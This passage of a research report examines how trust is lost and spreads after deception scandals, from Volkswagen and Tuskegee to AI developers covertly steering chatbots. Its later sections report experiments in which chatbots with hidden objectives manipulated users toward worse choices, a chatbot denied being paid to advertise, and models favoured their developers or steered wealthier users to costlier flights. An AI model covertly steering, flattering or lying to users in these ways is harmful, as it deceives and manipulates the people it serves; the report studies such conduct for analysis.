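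The lies also raised the share of participants who passed in round 2 by 35 points, so more of the deceived group lost money. Some of their later caution may have come from the loss itself. Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary this separately, but they observed that people who passed in the early rounds, and so lost money, tended to be more trusting later, which makes the loss a less likely explanation for the gap.

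### A scandal few people remembered

In November 2009, someone released thousands of emails between climate scientists in Britain and the United States. Critics said the emails showed researchers manipulating data and called the affair Climategate. Several investigations found no substance in these claims, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. At about the same time as the release, the UN's climate panel turned out to have published a badly mistaken date, 2035, for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers.

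Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) found in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell significantly between national surveys in 2008 and 2010. In the working-paper version, based on a survey taken within weeks of the Climategate email leak, they attributed part of the decline to the emails. But trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

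The affair had alarmed much of the scientific community, but by the following June it had made little impression on most Americans. In a Stanford University poll, about a third of respondents remembered hearing or reading about the emails, and 71% of those could not recall any details. Only about one in ten respondents remembered anything specific.

Jon Krosnick, who ran the Stanford polling, said scientists were overreacting. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, he acknowledged that public regard for scientists could have dropped sharply since his 2009 survey, but thought it very unlikely. He based this judgement on thirty years of studying public opinion rather than on a measurement.

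The evidence here points to a small effect more than to a quick recovery. Nobody followed the same people to see whether those who lost trust regained it, and a recession and changes in the weather may also have affected opinion between 2008 and 2010. The investigations rejected the accusation of dishonesty, so the case suggests what happens when the public hears an allegation of deception that doesn't hold up, which is much milder than what happened at Tuskegee.

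### What separates long losses from short ones

Lying is the best-tested reason for a loss of trust to last. Schweitzer and colleagues kept the partner's actions identical and changed only the false messages, so the slower recovery must have come from the lie, either directly or through the extra money it cost people. But they compared a liar with someone who silently took the money, not with someone who made an honest mistake. Slovic's asymmetry and Gillespie and Dietz's reasoning support the claim that trust recovers faster after errors than after deliberate wrongs, but this experiment did not test it.

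The lie in the experiment was also an explicit false promise, whereas developers who secretly steer a model often say nothing about it. The result applies most directly to a developer whose conduct contradicts something it has told users, such as Musk's promotion of Grok as truth-seeking or the model name in ChatGPT's menu. A developer that never mentioned the subject is somewhere between the partner who lied and the partner who said nothing, and the experiment doesn't show how close it is to either.

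Deception that singles out a group seems to damage trust more within that group. Alsan and Wanamaker found the largest effects among men who resembled the victims and lived near them, and the difference between daughters and sons in the Pakistani study fits the same pattern. Both studies tested how strongly people react, but neither followed the groups long enough to test whether those who identify with the victims also take longer to recover.

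These cases suggest but don't establish that bodily harm makes a loss of trust last longer. Tuskegee and the Catholic scandals involved terrible physical harm and had long consequences, while the climate emails injured nobody and their effect faded quickly. But the cases also differ in whether anyone was deceived, how long the wrong went on and how much the public had relied on the people responsible. No study here varied the harm while holding the rest constant. The experiment is slight evidence that a loss can outlast the offence without bodily harm, since a lie about $12 still affected people's choices four rounds later.

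Repeated revelations may also prolong the loss of trust, but nobody has isolated their effect. In the Catholic parishes, the damage built up over roughly four years as newspapers reported further victims, Church sanctions and court cases. Bottan and Perez-Truglia think this later news explains at least part of the build-up. They also point out that a school can survive on its savings for a few years after families start leaving, which could produce the same delay without new revelations. A better test would compare parishes where the news came out all at once with parishes where it came out in pieces. News of xAI's repeated embarrassments over Grok also came out in pieces, but there are no adequate trust figures for that case.

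The Catholic data allow a partial test of whether removing the person responsible shortens the loss. Some scandals hit the parish where the accused priest was working when the news broke. Others hit a parish where he had allegedly committed abuse in the past, and which he had often left long before. If his presence kept people away, the second group should have suffered less. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant difference, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

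Much of the anger was at bishops who had moved accused priests from parish to parish. Many of those bishops kept their positions, so this case doesn't show how dismissing the people in charge affects trust.

People also need to be able to see that conduct has improved. Catholics who had stopped going to church could not notice that a parish was better run, an example of the avoidance Slovic described. In the trust game, even participants who had refused to pass money saw their partner's fair returns. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recovery, and that trust may recover less when people break off contact after a betrayal. They could have tested this by hiding the partner's choice from anyone who kept the money, but did not.

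## How far the loss spreads

The Catholic abuse scandals sent some parishioners to other denominations, at least for a few years. After Madoff's fraud was exposed, however, investors also withdrew money from advisers who had nothing to do with him. A scandal at one AI developer could likewise send customers to its rivals or reduce trust in them too. The best evidence on which is more likely comes from the car industry.

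### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. About 500,000 of its diesel cars in the United States contained software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then, so the cars polluted far more on the road. The scandal is one of the closest earlier parallels to hidden steering, because owners could not tell from driving their cars that the software was doing this.

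In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019, later revised), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues asked whether the Volkswagen scandal hurt BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the other German makes on sale in the United States. German carmakers had long used their shared reputation to sell cars. In a 2014 commercial, Volkswagen claimed that everyone knew the best cars came from Germany. In the month of the scandal, American publications mentioned "German engineering" in 130 articles, about five times as many as usual.

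Bachmann and colleagues first used difference-in-differences to compare the three German makes with non-German makes. Sales of the two groups had grown at similar rates before the scandal. Afterwards, growth at the German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. The fall was 8.4 points for non-diesel cars alone, so a new dislike of diesel can't explain most of the overall fall.

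This comparison could not isolate the damage to reputation, because BMW could have gained buyers who rejected Volkswagen while losing others who now thought less of German cars. Bachmann and colleagues therefore built a model of how households choose a car. Each household scores every car on its price, weight, power and fuel economy, and buys the one with the highest score or none at all. After the scandal, a car's score can also change because it belongs to the Volkswagen Group (which includes Audi and Porsche), because it is another German make, or because it runs on diesel. A petrol BMW's score reflects only the change for other German makes, and a diesel Chevrolet's only the change for diesel, so the researchers can use differences in the sales of such cars to estimate each change separately.

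To predict where Volkswagen's lost customers would go, the model uses a survey in which new-car buyers named the other car they had considered most seriously.

They then simulated the American market of 2014 with the three changes switched on and off. With all three on, the other German makes sold 165,965 fewer cars, a fall of 23.5%. These makes gained 77,342 sales from Volkswagen's loss of appeal, and the diesel effect made almost no difference. The damage to their own reputation reduced their sales by 244,607 cars, or 34.6% of their annual sales. On average, buyers valued their cars at $2,057 less than before, about two thirds of the $3,057 drop for Volkswagen Group cars, although the EPA had not accused these other companies.

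The 2019 version of the paper put the loss at about 105,000 cars, which seems hard to reconcile with these figures. The table shows the calculation behind each version's total.

| Effect on other German makes' US sales | 2019 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to their reputation | −472,084 | −244,607 |
| Customers gained from Volkswagen | +398,032 | +77,342 |
| Change in demand for diesel | −30,609 | +1,300 |
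| Net effect | −104,661 | −165,965 |

The 105,000 is a net loss, while the 34.6% includes only the damage to reputation. The two versions also simulate different years, 2016 and 2014. But the biggest difference is probably that the 2019 version did not use the survey of second choices. Its model treated German cars as very close substitutes, so it predicted that almost 400,000 Volkswagen customers would switch to other German makes, more than the number of cars the Volkswagen brand had sold in the United States in 2014. Sales of those makes had not risen, which the model could explain only with an enormous loss of reputation.

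Even the revised estimates are uncertain. The margin of error on the $2,057 loss runs from zero to about $4,200. Together, the two versions imply that the other German makes sold about 706,000 cars in 2014 and 694,000 in 2016, a fall of less than 2% in a market that grew by about 6%. Most of the estimated 34.6% drop in sales is therefore a shortfall against the model's prediction rather than a decline from 2014. The 9.2-point relative fall is better supported, but it probably understates the damage to reputation because customers gained from Volkswagen offset some of these makes' losses.

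Bachmann and colleagues think it more likely that buyers disliked anything associated with Volkswagen than that they suspected BMW and Mercedes of cheating too. The university researchers whose road tests led to Volkswagen's exposure had also tested a BMW, and it passed. Google searches for BMW and Mercedes did not rise after the news. On Twitter, positive posts about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12% of the total, but negative posts did not increase.

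This is reasonable evidence, though people can suspect a company without searching for it. The suspicion would also have had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American allegations of emissions cheating, without admitting them.

### What Volkswagen itself lost

In the 2019 version, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal cut the Volkswagen brand's American sales by 67% in 2016, from a hypothetical 989,446 cars to the actual 322,902. This estimate can't be taken literally, because the brand had sold only about 367,000 cars in 2014. The calculation removes the scandal's damage to Volkswagen's appeal but not to that of BMW and Mercedes, so the hypothetical Volkswagen takes many of their customers. Actual sales fell about 12% between 2014 and 2016. Diesels had made up about a fifth of Volkswagen's American sales before the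 company stopped selling them there, so the fall might have happened even if buyers' trust hadn't changed.

In Germany, the Volkswagen brand's share of new cars fell from about 21% in 2015 to just under 20% in 2016. Worldwide, the Volkswagen Group overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker in 2016. In a poll soon after the emissions scandal broke, about two thirds of Germans still trusted the company. Volkswagen was a large employer and a familiar part of German life, and many people had driven its cars for years without trouble.

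Investors reacted much more strongly. Volkswagen's American-traded shares fell by a third in two trading days and were still 24% below their earlier price almost a year later. But shareholders also expected huge fines, and the company agreed to a $15 billion settlement in the United States, so the share price is a poor measure of customers' trust.

### When rivals lose and when they gain

A rival gains if customers see its product as a good replacement and don't think the company resembles the offender. Bachmann and colleagues point out that these conditions tend to conflict, because firms similar enough to share a reputation usually make similar products. In their model, Japanese, Korean and American carmakers gained less than 1% in sales from Volkswagen's lost customers. They escaped the damage to German carmakers' reputations, but few Volkswagen buyers saw their cars as a second choice.

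The 2007 toy recalls in the United States suggest that customers sometimes avoid a type of product rather than a company or country. Most of the recalls were for lead, and almost all the recalled toys came from China. The economists Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that infant and preschool toy makers with no recalls sold about 25% less that Christmas than in earlier years. Yet when a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. After a revelation about one chatbot, users might similarly stop asking any chatbot for medical advice but still use that one to write emails.

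The marketing researchers Roehm and Tybout found that a scandal is also more likely to spread when the offending brand is typical of its category, or when the scandal concerns something the whole category has in common. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) illustrates their work with a scandal over Burger King's meat that lowered people's opinion of Wendy's. Roehm and Tybout also found that a rival's denial helped if people already suspected that rival, but backfired if they did not.

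By this reasoning, a revelation about ChatGPT should spread further than one about Grok, because many people think of ChatGPT as the standard chatbot and associate Grok with Musk. The spread also depends on what was hidden. People can infer little about Google from an instruction to protect Musk from criticism. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 used methods available to any developer, so they gave customers more reason to wonder whether other developers were doing the same.

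Research on political scandals suggests that a scandal can lower people's trust in a group while raising their trust in its other members. In *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians* (1992), the psychologists Schwarz and Bless reminded some German students of a notorious scandal before asking them about politicians. These students trusted politicians in general less than students who had not been reminded, but they trusted particular other politicians more. People think of the disgraced politician as part of the group when they judge politicians in general, but they compare other individual politicians with him, which makes almost all of them seem honest.

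This was a student experiment that measured immediate reactions, and BMW evidently did not benefit from the comparison with Volkswagen. Still, it suggests that poll results could depend on whom the question names. After a revelation about Grok, polls could show a loss of trust in "AI companies" but a gain in trust in Google.

### One AI and all AIs

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants to test whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. In one, participants read a story based on real events in Arkansas, where the state cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm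 and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap when they read about false accusations of benefit fraud, so ignorance of computers does not seem to explain the gap.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise because they assume algorithms are much alike. When the researchers told participants that the failing algorithm came from a varied group, the rating for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. Human oversight of the algorithm also removed the gap between the ratings for algorithms and people.

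Parents who had read about an algorithm's mistake said they were less willing to apply for family benefits than parents who had read about a person's mistake. In another experiment, participants read about a failure in one police department's efforts to prevent child abuse. They then rated their trust in a different department as 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm for this work and 4.02 if it used a person. Some of that gap may reflect a dislike of algorithms in child protection, regardless of the first department's failure. Both experiments compared one kind of failure with another, not with normal performance, so they don't show how far trust fell.

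They also concerned mistakes rather than dishonesty. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested deliberate wrongdoing. In its second experiment, 684 Americans read about an assistant called Ezal, described to some as an AI and to others as a human. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, Ezal downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7.

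| Rated likelihood of immoral behaviour | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The rise for AIs in general was about two fifths of the rise for Ezal the AI. One human's sabotage did not significantly change participants' view of humans in general. One bad example changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, but even after reading about the AI's sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

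The comparison is also rather uneven, because everyone already knows many humans. Manoli and colleagues' first experiment compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, and one member's misconduct affected opinions of the whole group by a similar amount in both cases. People may generalise readily about any narrow or unfamiliar group, and AI developers could be such a group. Both experiments used a short fictional story and recorded immediate reactions, so they don't show whether the effect would last.

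More recent work supports the same conclusion. In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people generalised more from AI errors than from human ones. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* traced this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

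Biswas and colleagues studied how expectations spread between different uses of a single AI. They had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. For every 10 percentage points more accurate people believed the assistant was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. If the same pattern held after hidden steering was revealed, someone whose estimate of a chatbot's accuracy in one subject fell by 20 points would expect it to be 6 to 8 points less accurate in the next.

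That calculation assumes that the first belief causes the second, but some of the link may come from people who are optimistic about AI whatever the task. Participants also changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a lowered expectation might persist through many accurate answers. This makes it plausible that hidden limits on one kind of work, such as those in Claude Fable 5, would lead users to doubt the model's other answers.

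In all these experiments, the AI itself failed or misbehaved. Hidden steering is a decision by people at a company, which could limit how far distrust spreads. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail, giving algorithms 5.14 out of 7, people 4.46 and brands 4.21. They mostly blamed the brand's mistake on human decisions.

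How far distrust spreads may therefore depend on how people hear the story. If they hear that "an AI was hiding things from its users", they may trust AI less in general, whereas if they hear that "xAI told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk", they may mainly blame xAI. But the brand experiment, too, concerned an error rather than deception, and Volkswagen's deception hurt other German carmakers even though it was plainly a decision by people at one company.

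### Which groups the public might use

There is little direct evidence on how people group AI developers after a revelation. People do distinguish some companies from others. In CNBC's poll, young Americans trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft more than any other AI executive listed. But no single revelation produced those differences, and they may not protect a well-regarded company when a rival's scandal raises doubts about methods both companies use.

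Nationality could matter as much for AI as it did for cars. In January 2025, Texas banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps from state devices. Texas cited security rather than steering, but the ban grouped the companies by country. American developers also appeal to national interest. Anthropic, for example, defended its safeguards as protecting an American lead in chips. If European customers come to see "American AI" as a single category, the other American laboratories could lose business abroad after a scandal at one of them. At home, where people know the companies better, the same scandal might damage only the brand involved.

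Chatbots are also easier to replace than cars. A dissatisfied subscriber can try a rival the same day, so rivals could gain users quickly even if those users trust them less than before. Developers of open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, might gain the most from a scandal about hidden instructions or filters, because the customer controls the software around the model. Their advantage would be smaller if the steering had been trained into the model.

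Bachmann and colleagues could compare BMW with Toyota because American buyers did not think of Toyota as German. If people blame AI in general, researchers will have no unaffected chatbot maker for comparison.

### Regulators and auditors

Volkswagen's cars passed official laboratory tests for years before university researchers measured their emissions on the road. People could reasonably have blamed the EPA for approving the cars or credited it for later exposing them, but Bachmann and colleagues measured neither reaction.

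Politics offers some evidence that distrust of individuals can spread to their institution. In *Politicians, Scandals, and Trust in Government* (2004), Bowler and Karp found that voters whose own representative had been involved in a scandal also thought less of the legislature. The effect may be weaker for regulators, because a legislature is made up of its members, whereas a regulator is supposed to be independent of the companies it oversees. Distrust should spread more easily to a regulator that approved the steered model, used it or ignored warnings about it. Government agencies that buy chatbots risk losing trust in the same way, as the experiment with the police departments suggests.

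Auditors depend even more on being believed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The accounting researchers Chaney and Philipich found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell when the firm admitted in January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. They concluded that investors had begun to doubt Andersen's other audits. Later researchers blamed much of the fall on unrelated bad news, especially for energy companies, so the size of the effect is disputed. Andersen's clients nevertheless left in large numbers that year, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. An AI auditor that missed a secret instruction at one developer could spread distrust in the same way, since customers would have a reason to doubt its reports on the other developers it had certified.

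## How well the old cases predict reactions to AI

Researchers tend to study scandals that did noticeable damage, so the published record overstates how much trust a company typically loses after a revelation. Suppose reporters catch ten companies deceiving their customers, and trust in those companies falls by 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 12 and 24 points. The average loss is 5 points, and the median is 2. But if the last two companies get most of the news coverage and economists write papers only about them, the average loss in those papers will be 18 points.

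Random error makes this worse. Suppose the true loss is always 3 points and each study has a margin of error of 6 points. Only estimated losses of more than 6 points will be statistically significant. If journals publish only those, every published estimate will be more than double the true loss.

The research on Catholic parishes is least affected by this problem, because Bottan and Perez-Truglia collected thousands of scandals instead of picking a famous one. Most were presumably little known outside their area, and their average effect on religious employment was modest.

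The famous cases are still the right comparison for a developer caught in something as notorious as Madoff's fraud, but they are a poor guide to smaller revelations such as WhatsApp's hidden help-page instructions, which most WhatsApp users have probably never heard of. The known AI cases are also unrepresentative, since they are the ones that made the news.

Experiments avoid part of the problem, because researchers choose the deception before they know how people will react. Several teams have secretly used AI to steer people, and some also recorded what happened when people found out.

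### Steering that people did not notice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make decisions with the help of an AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. For products, the worse options were one that did not exist, one that was over budget and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the adviser for at least ten turns.

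The first of the study's three advisers was neutral and had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden objective in its prompt, which awarded it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and 0 for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three received a profile of the participant's personality.

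The final version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to a blog post about it, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden objective moved preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, compared with the neutral adviser. Most people still liked the advice.

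| Participants who called the adviser helpful | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The manipulation tactics did not reliably add to the adviser's influence, but they may have made people more suspicious. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the adviser had ulterior motives, but some raised the possibility themselves. In the financial decisions, none of the participants with the neutral adviser did so, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden objective and 29% of those whose adviser also had the tactics.

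The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost money or a friend by following bad advice. The researchers wrote the users' requests and invented unbranded products, so participants had no experience of their own to check the adviser's claims against. People probably resist more when they are spending their own money on brands they know. Participants also gave their ratings before the researchers told them about the hidden objective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that satisfied users can be steered towards bad choices, but it did not measure how they felt once they found out.

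In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a far smaller effect in more realistic conditions. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

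Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The secret persuasion did have a detectable effect on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, but it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

The main obstacle was that people seldom discuss basic income with a chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. The opinions of people who did hear the arguments shifted only about twice as much as the group average. A typical conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

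The two experiments are compatible, because Sabour's participants spent ten turns discussing the decision that the adviser was trying to influence. Steering seems to be powerful when users raise the developer's preferred subject themselves, and weak when the chatbot has to bring it into a conversation about something else. Someone who asks WhatsApp's support chatbot how to delete an account has already raised the subject. A voter whose chatbot has secret political instructions is usually talking to it about something else, and will often have nothing to notice.

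Some of the voters noticed something. On five-point scales, the steered group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher than the other participants did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also about 0.14 points less willing to keep using it and 0.13 less willing to recommend it. Yet they reported trusting it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the message counts are weak evidence of trust because participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The ratings suggest that vague suspicion slightly reduces goodwill toward a developer, but nobody had told these people what the chatbot was doing.

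### What people did once they were told

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested secret advertising in *GenAI Advertising*. They told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then had them use the chatbot for writing and planning tasks. One group got an ordinary chatbot. In the other two groups, the chatbot worked products into its answers whenever they were remotely relevant. One of these groups saw a small "Sponsored" link with the ads, and the other did not.

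At least two thirds of the people in each advertising group noticed brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. When Tang and colleagues used the stronger of their two models, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than answers with no advertisements. In a later article for The Media Online, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) reported that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

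Opinions changed once participants learned about the advertising. They called it manipulative and intrusive, and some said they felt angry and tricked. One participant had asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, was told no, and later complained, "It LIED to me." Another said they had thought of chatbots as educational, "like a library or school", and that advertisements made chatbots seem less educational.

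Much of this hostility was towards the idea of advertising in chatbots, whether or not it was secret. Tang and colleagues asked all participants about its benefits and drawbacks. Answers leaned negative for 58% of those who had seen no advertisements and 71% of those in the advertising groups. Only 22 of the 179 participants said that advertisements had reduced their trust in the chatbot. The experiment lasted about half an hour, so it measured first reactions and not whether anyone would have stopped using the product.

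The best evidence on what people do after a revelation comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, a fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. When people used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22% chose one, about what chance would produce. When people used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61% did. Fewer than a quarter of the chatbot group said they had noticed any bias.

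Participants could then keep the book or take $1. After they chose, Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, and let them choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Between 30% and 39% of each group had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built through conversation may be especially fragile once people learn of a commercial motive.

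The 5-point fall is small, but the choice was about the book, not the chatbot. A reader could still want the novel and decide never to take that chatbot's advice again. Not everyone in these groups had chosen a sponsored book, so the fall may have been larger among people the chatbot had successfully steered. However, the fall was just as large in a group that had known about the sponsorship while shopping. These people already knew the secret, so they may have been reacting to hearing researchers describe the chatbot as manipulative.

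Learning about the steering may also fail to undo its effects. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, in Neuroscience News, describes an experiment with more than 2,500 people in which a writing assistant's biased suggestions shifted their views on subjects such as the death penalty. Telling participants about the bias afterwards did not reverse the shift, so people can stop trusting a chatbot and still keep the opinions it gave them.

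No participant in these experiments learned that a company they already relied on had deceived them. They were deceived by university researchers, who explained the deception at the end and didn't need their trust afterward. A customer who learns of a company's deception from a newspaper has more reason to be angry, but habits and subscriptions make it harder to leave. The experiments suggest that people will condemn the steering and that most will stand by choices they have already made, but they don't show how many would leave the developer.

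### Bias that nobody ordered

The software that investigators found in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, so its purpose was hard to dispute. A biased answer from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of intent, because models can favour their developers without being told to.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such favouritism by asking models the same question many times and changing only the name of a company. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities, which are more encouraging to an investor, when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

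A model might reasonably read the investment question as partly about the company it names, so Betley and colleagues also asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with the current approach. This question mentioned one company, only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Two recent Claude models still gave more optimistic answers when the tag was Anthropic's.

The choice of evidence can also bias an answer. In another test, an engineer with an interesting job was offered better-paid but duller work, and asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the engineer already worked at Anthropic. The paper exists and is relevant, so a user checking the references would find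 nothing wrong. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about offers from Anthropic, while most of the other models almost never did.

These biases were often small, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly. The tests also can't identify the cause of the biases. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude discourages it from favouring the company's interests when helping users, which makes deliberate training an unlikely explanation. But a model secretly trained to favour its developer could give the same pattern of answers.

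Blame is also hard to assign when a company gives a model a hint and the model goes beyond it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, without requiring, that they favour certain airlines, whose flights cost much more than the alternatives. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

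Gemini 3 Pro recommended the more expensive flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor, though nobody had told it to treat them differently. If a travel company used this assistant and a newspaper exposed the pattern, the company could truthfully say that it had never ordered discrimination by wealth, and Google could say that it had not written the prompt. Customers would have good reason to be angry but would struggle to say which company had wronged them.

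### How AI differs from the older cases

Most people steered by a developer won't notice any harm. Someone who books a more expensive flight on a chatbot's advice may never learn that a cheaper one existed. This should reduce the loss of trust, since investors and Pakistani parents reacted most strongly when they saw themselves or their children as likely victims. Volkswagen's customers couldn't feel the extra pollution either, and most Germans still trusted the company soon after the scandal broke. People who use a chatbot for work they can't easily check, like the researchers who relied on Claude Fable 5, are the exception because they can't rule out having been harmed.

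Conversations with a chatbot are often personal, which probably makes the loss of trust larger. In Salvi's experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell significantly after the revelation, even when the chatbot had only shown sponsored books first and described them neutrally. The share barely fell for the search engine, which had done much the same thing. One of Tang's participants opened the profile the chatbot had inferred from their messages and found it "creepy". Users can also go back through months of their own conversations and wonder which answers someone had tampered with.

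After Madoff's arrest, advisers who also did financial planning, and so had closer relationships with their clients, largely kept them. Because these advisers had done nothing wrong, their case suggests only that closeness may protect a company from someone else's scandal. Closeness may still make a company's own scandal more painful.

Steering is also harder to detect in private chats than in public posts. Grok's remarks about South Africa appeared publicly on X, where anyone could compare them. In private chats, each user sees only their own answers and can't spot the pattern. The steering can therefore go on longer and affect more people before anyone reveals it, which should increase the resulting loss of trust.

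Daily dependence on AI should make the fall in use smaller. Pakistani parents who lost trust could avoid vaccination by doing nothing, but a person who uses a chatbot every day has to make an effort to stop. Familiarity also builds trust slowly. In the first four weeks of Velez's study, before any steering began, participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Heavy users would probably complain but keep using AI, as Facebook's did after Cambridge Analytica, while occasional users can give it up more easily.

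A few companies control the most widely used chatbots, whereas investors who lost faith in one adviser had thousands of others to choose from. The effect on one AI developer could therefore be very different from the effect on the industry. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users moved to Gemini, OpenAI would lose 80 million users and total use of AI would not change. Concentration makes the loss of total use smaller, because people who want a capable chatbot have few alternatives to the large developers. It probably makes the loss of stated trust in the industry larger, since one company can account for most of a person's experience of AI.

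Leaving a developer can also be harder than it looks. Many businesses build their own assistants on the same few models, and their customers may not know which one they are using. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest could still end up using the same model on an airline's website.

The initial loss of trust should be smaller when intent is in doubt, because people who aren't sure that anyone meant to deceive them are more likely to see a mistake than a lie. Developers accused of steering can now cite Betley's results and argue that models sometimes favour their makers without anyone intending it. The argument will be true in some cases and an excuse in others, and outsiders will seldom be able to tell which. It may also make people suspect honest rivals, since any company's model could have an unintended bias.

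The excuse is risky for a developer that did give the order. An internal message or a former employee could later expose it as a lie, and lying slowed the recovery of trust in Schweitzer's experiment.

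## Which disclosure practices reduce the loss

A developer can disclose steering before it releases a model, when it finds a problem itself, or after someone else exposes the steering. Early disclosure leaves less for others to expose, but it also invites criticism of steering that the public might never have discovered.

### Before release

After Grok's unsolicited comments about South Africa in May 2025, AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* urged every developer to publish its system prompt, as xAI had just done. Someone who wants to bias a chatbot quickly will usually edit the system prompt, and if the prompt is public, outsiders can see the edit and object.

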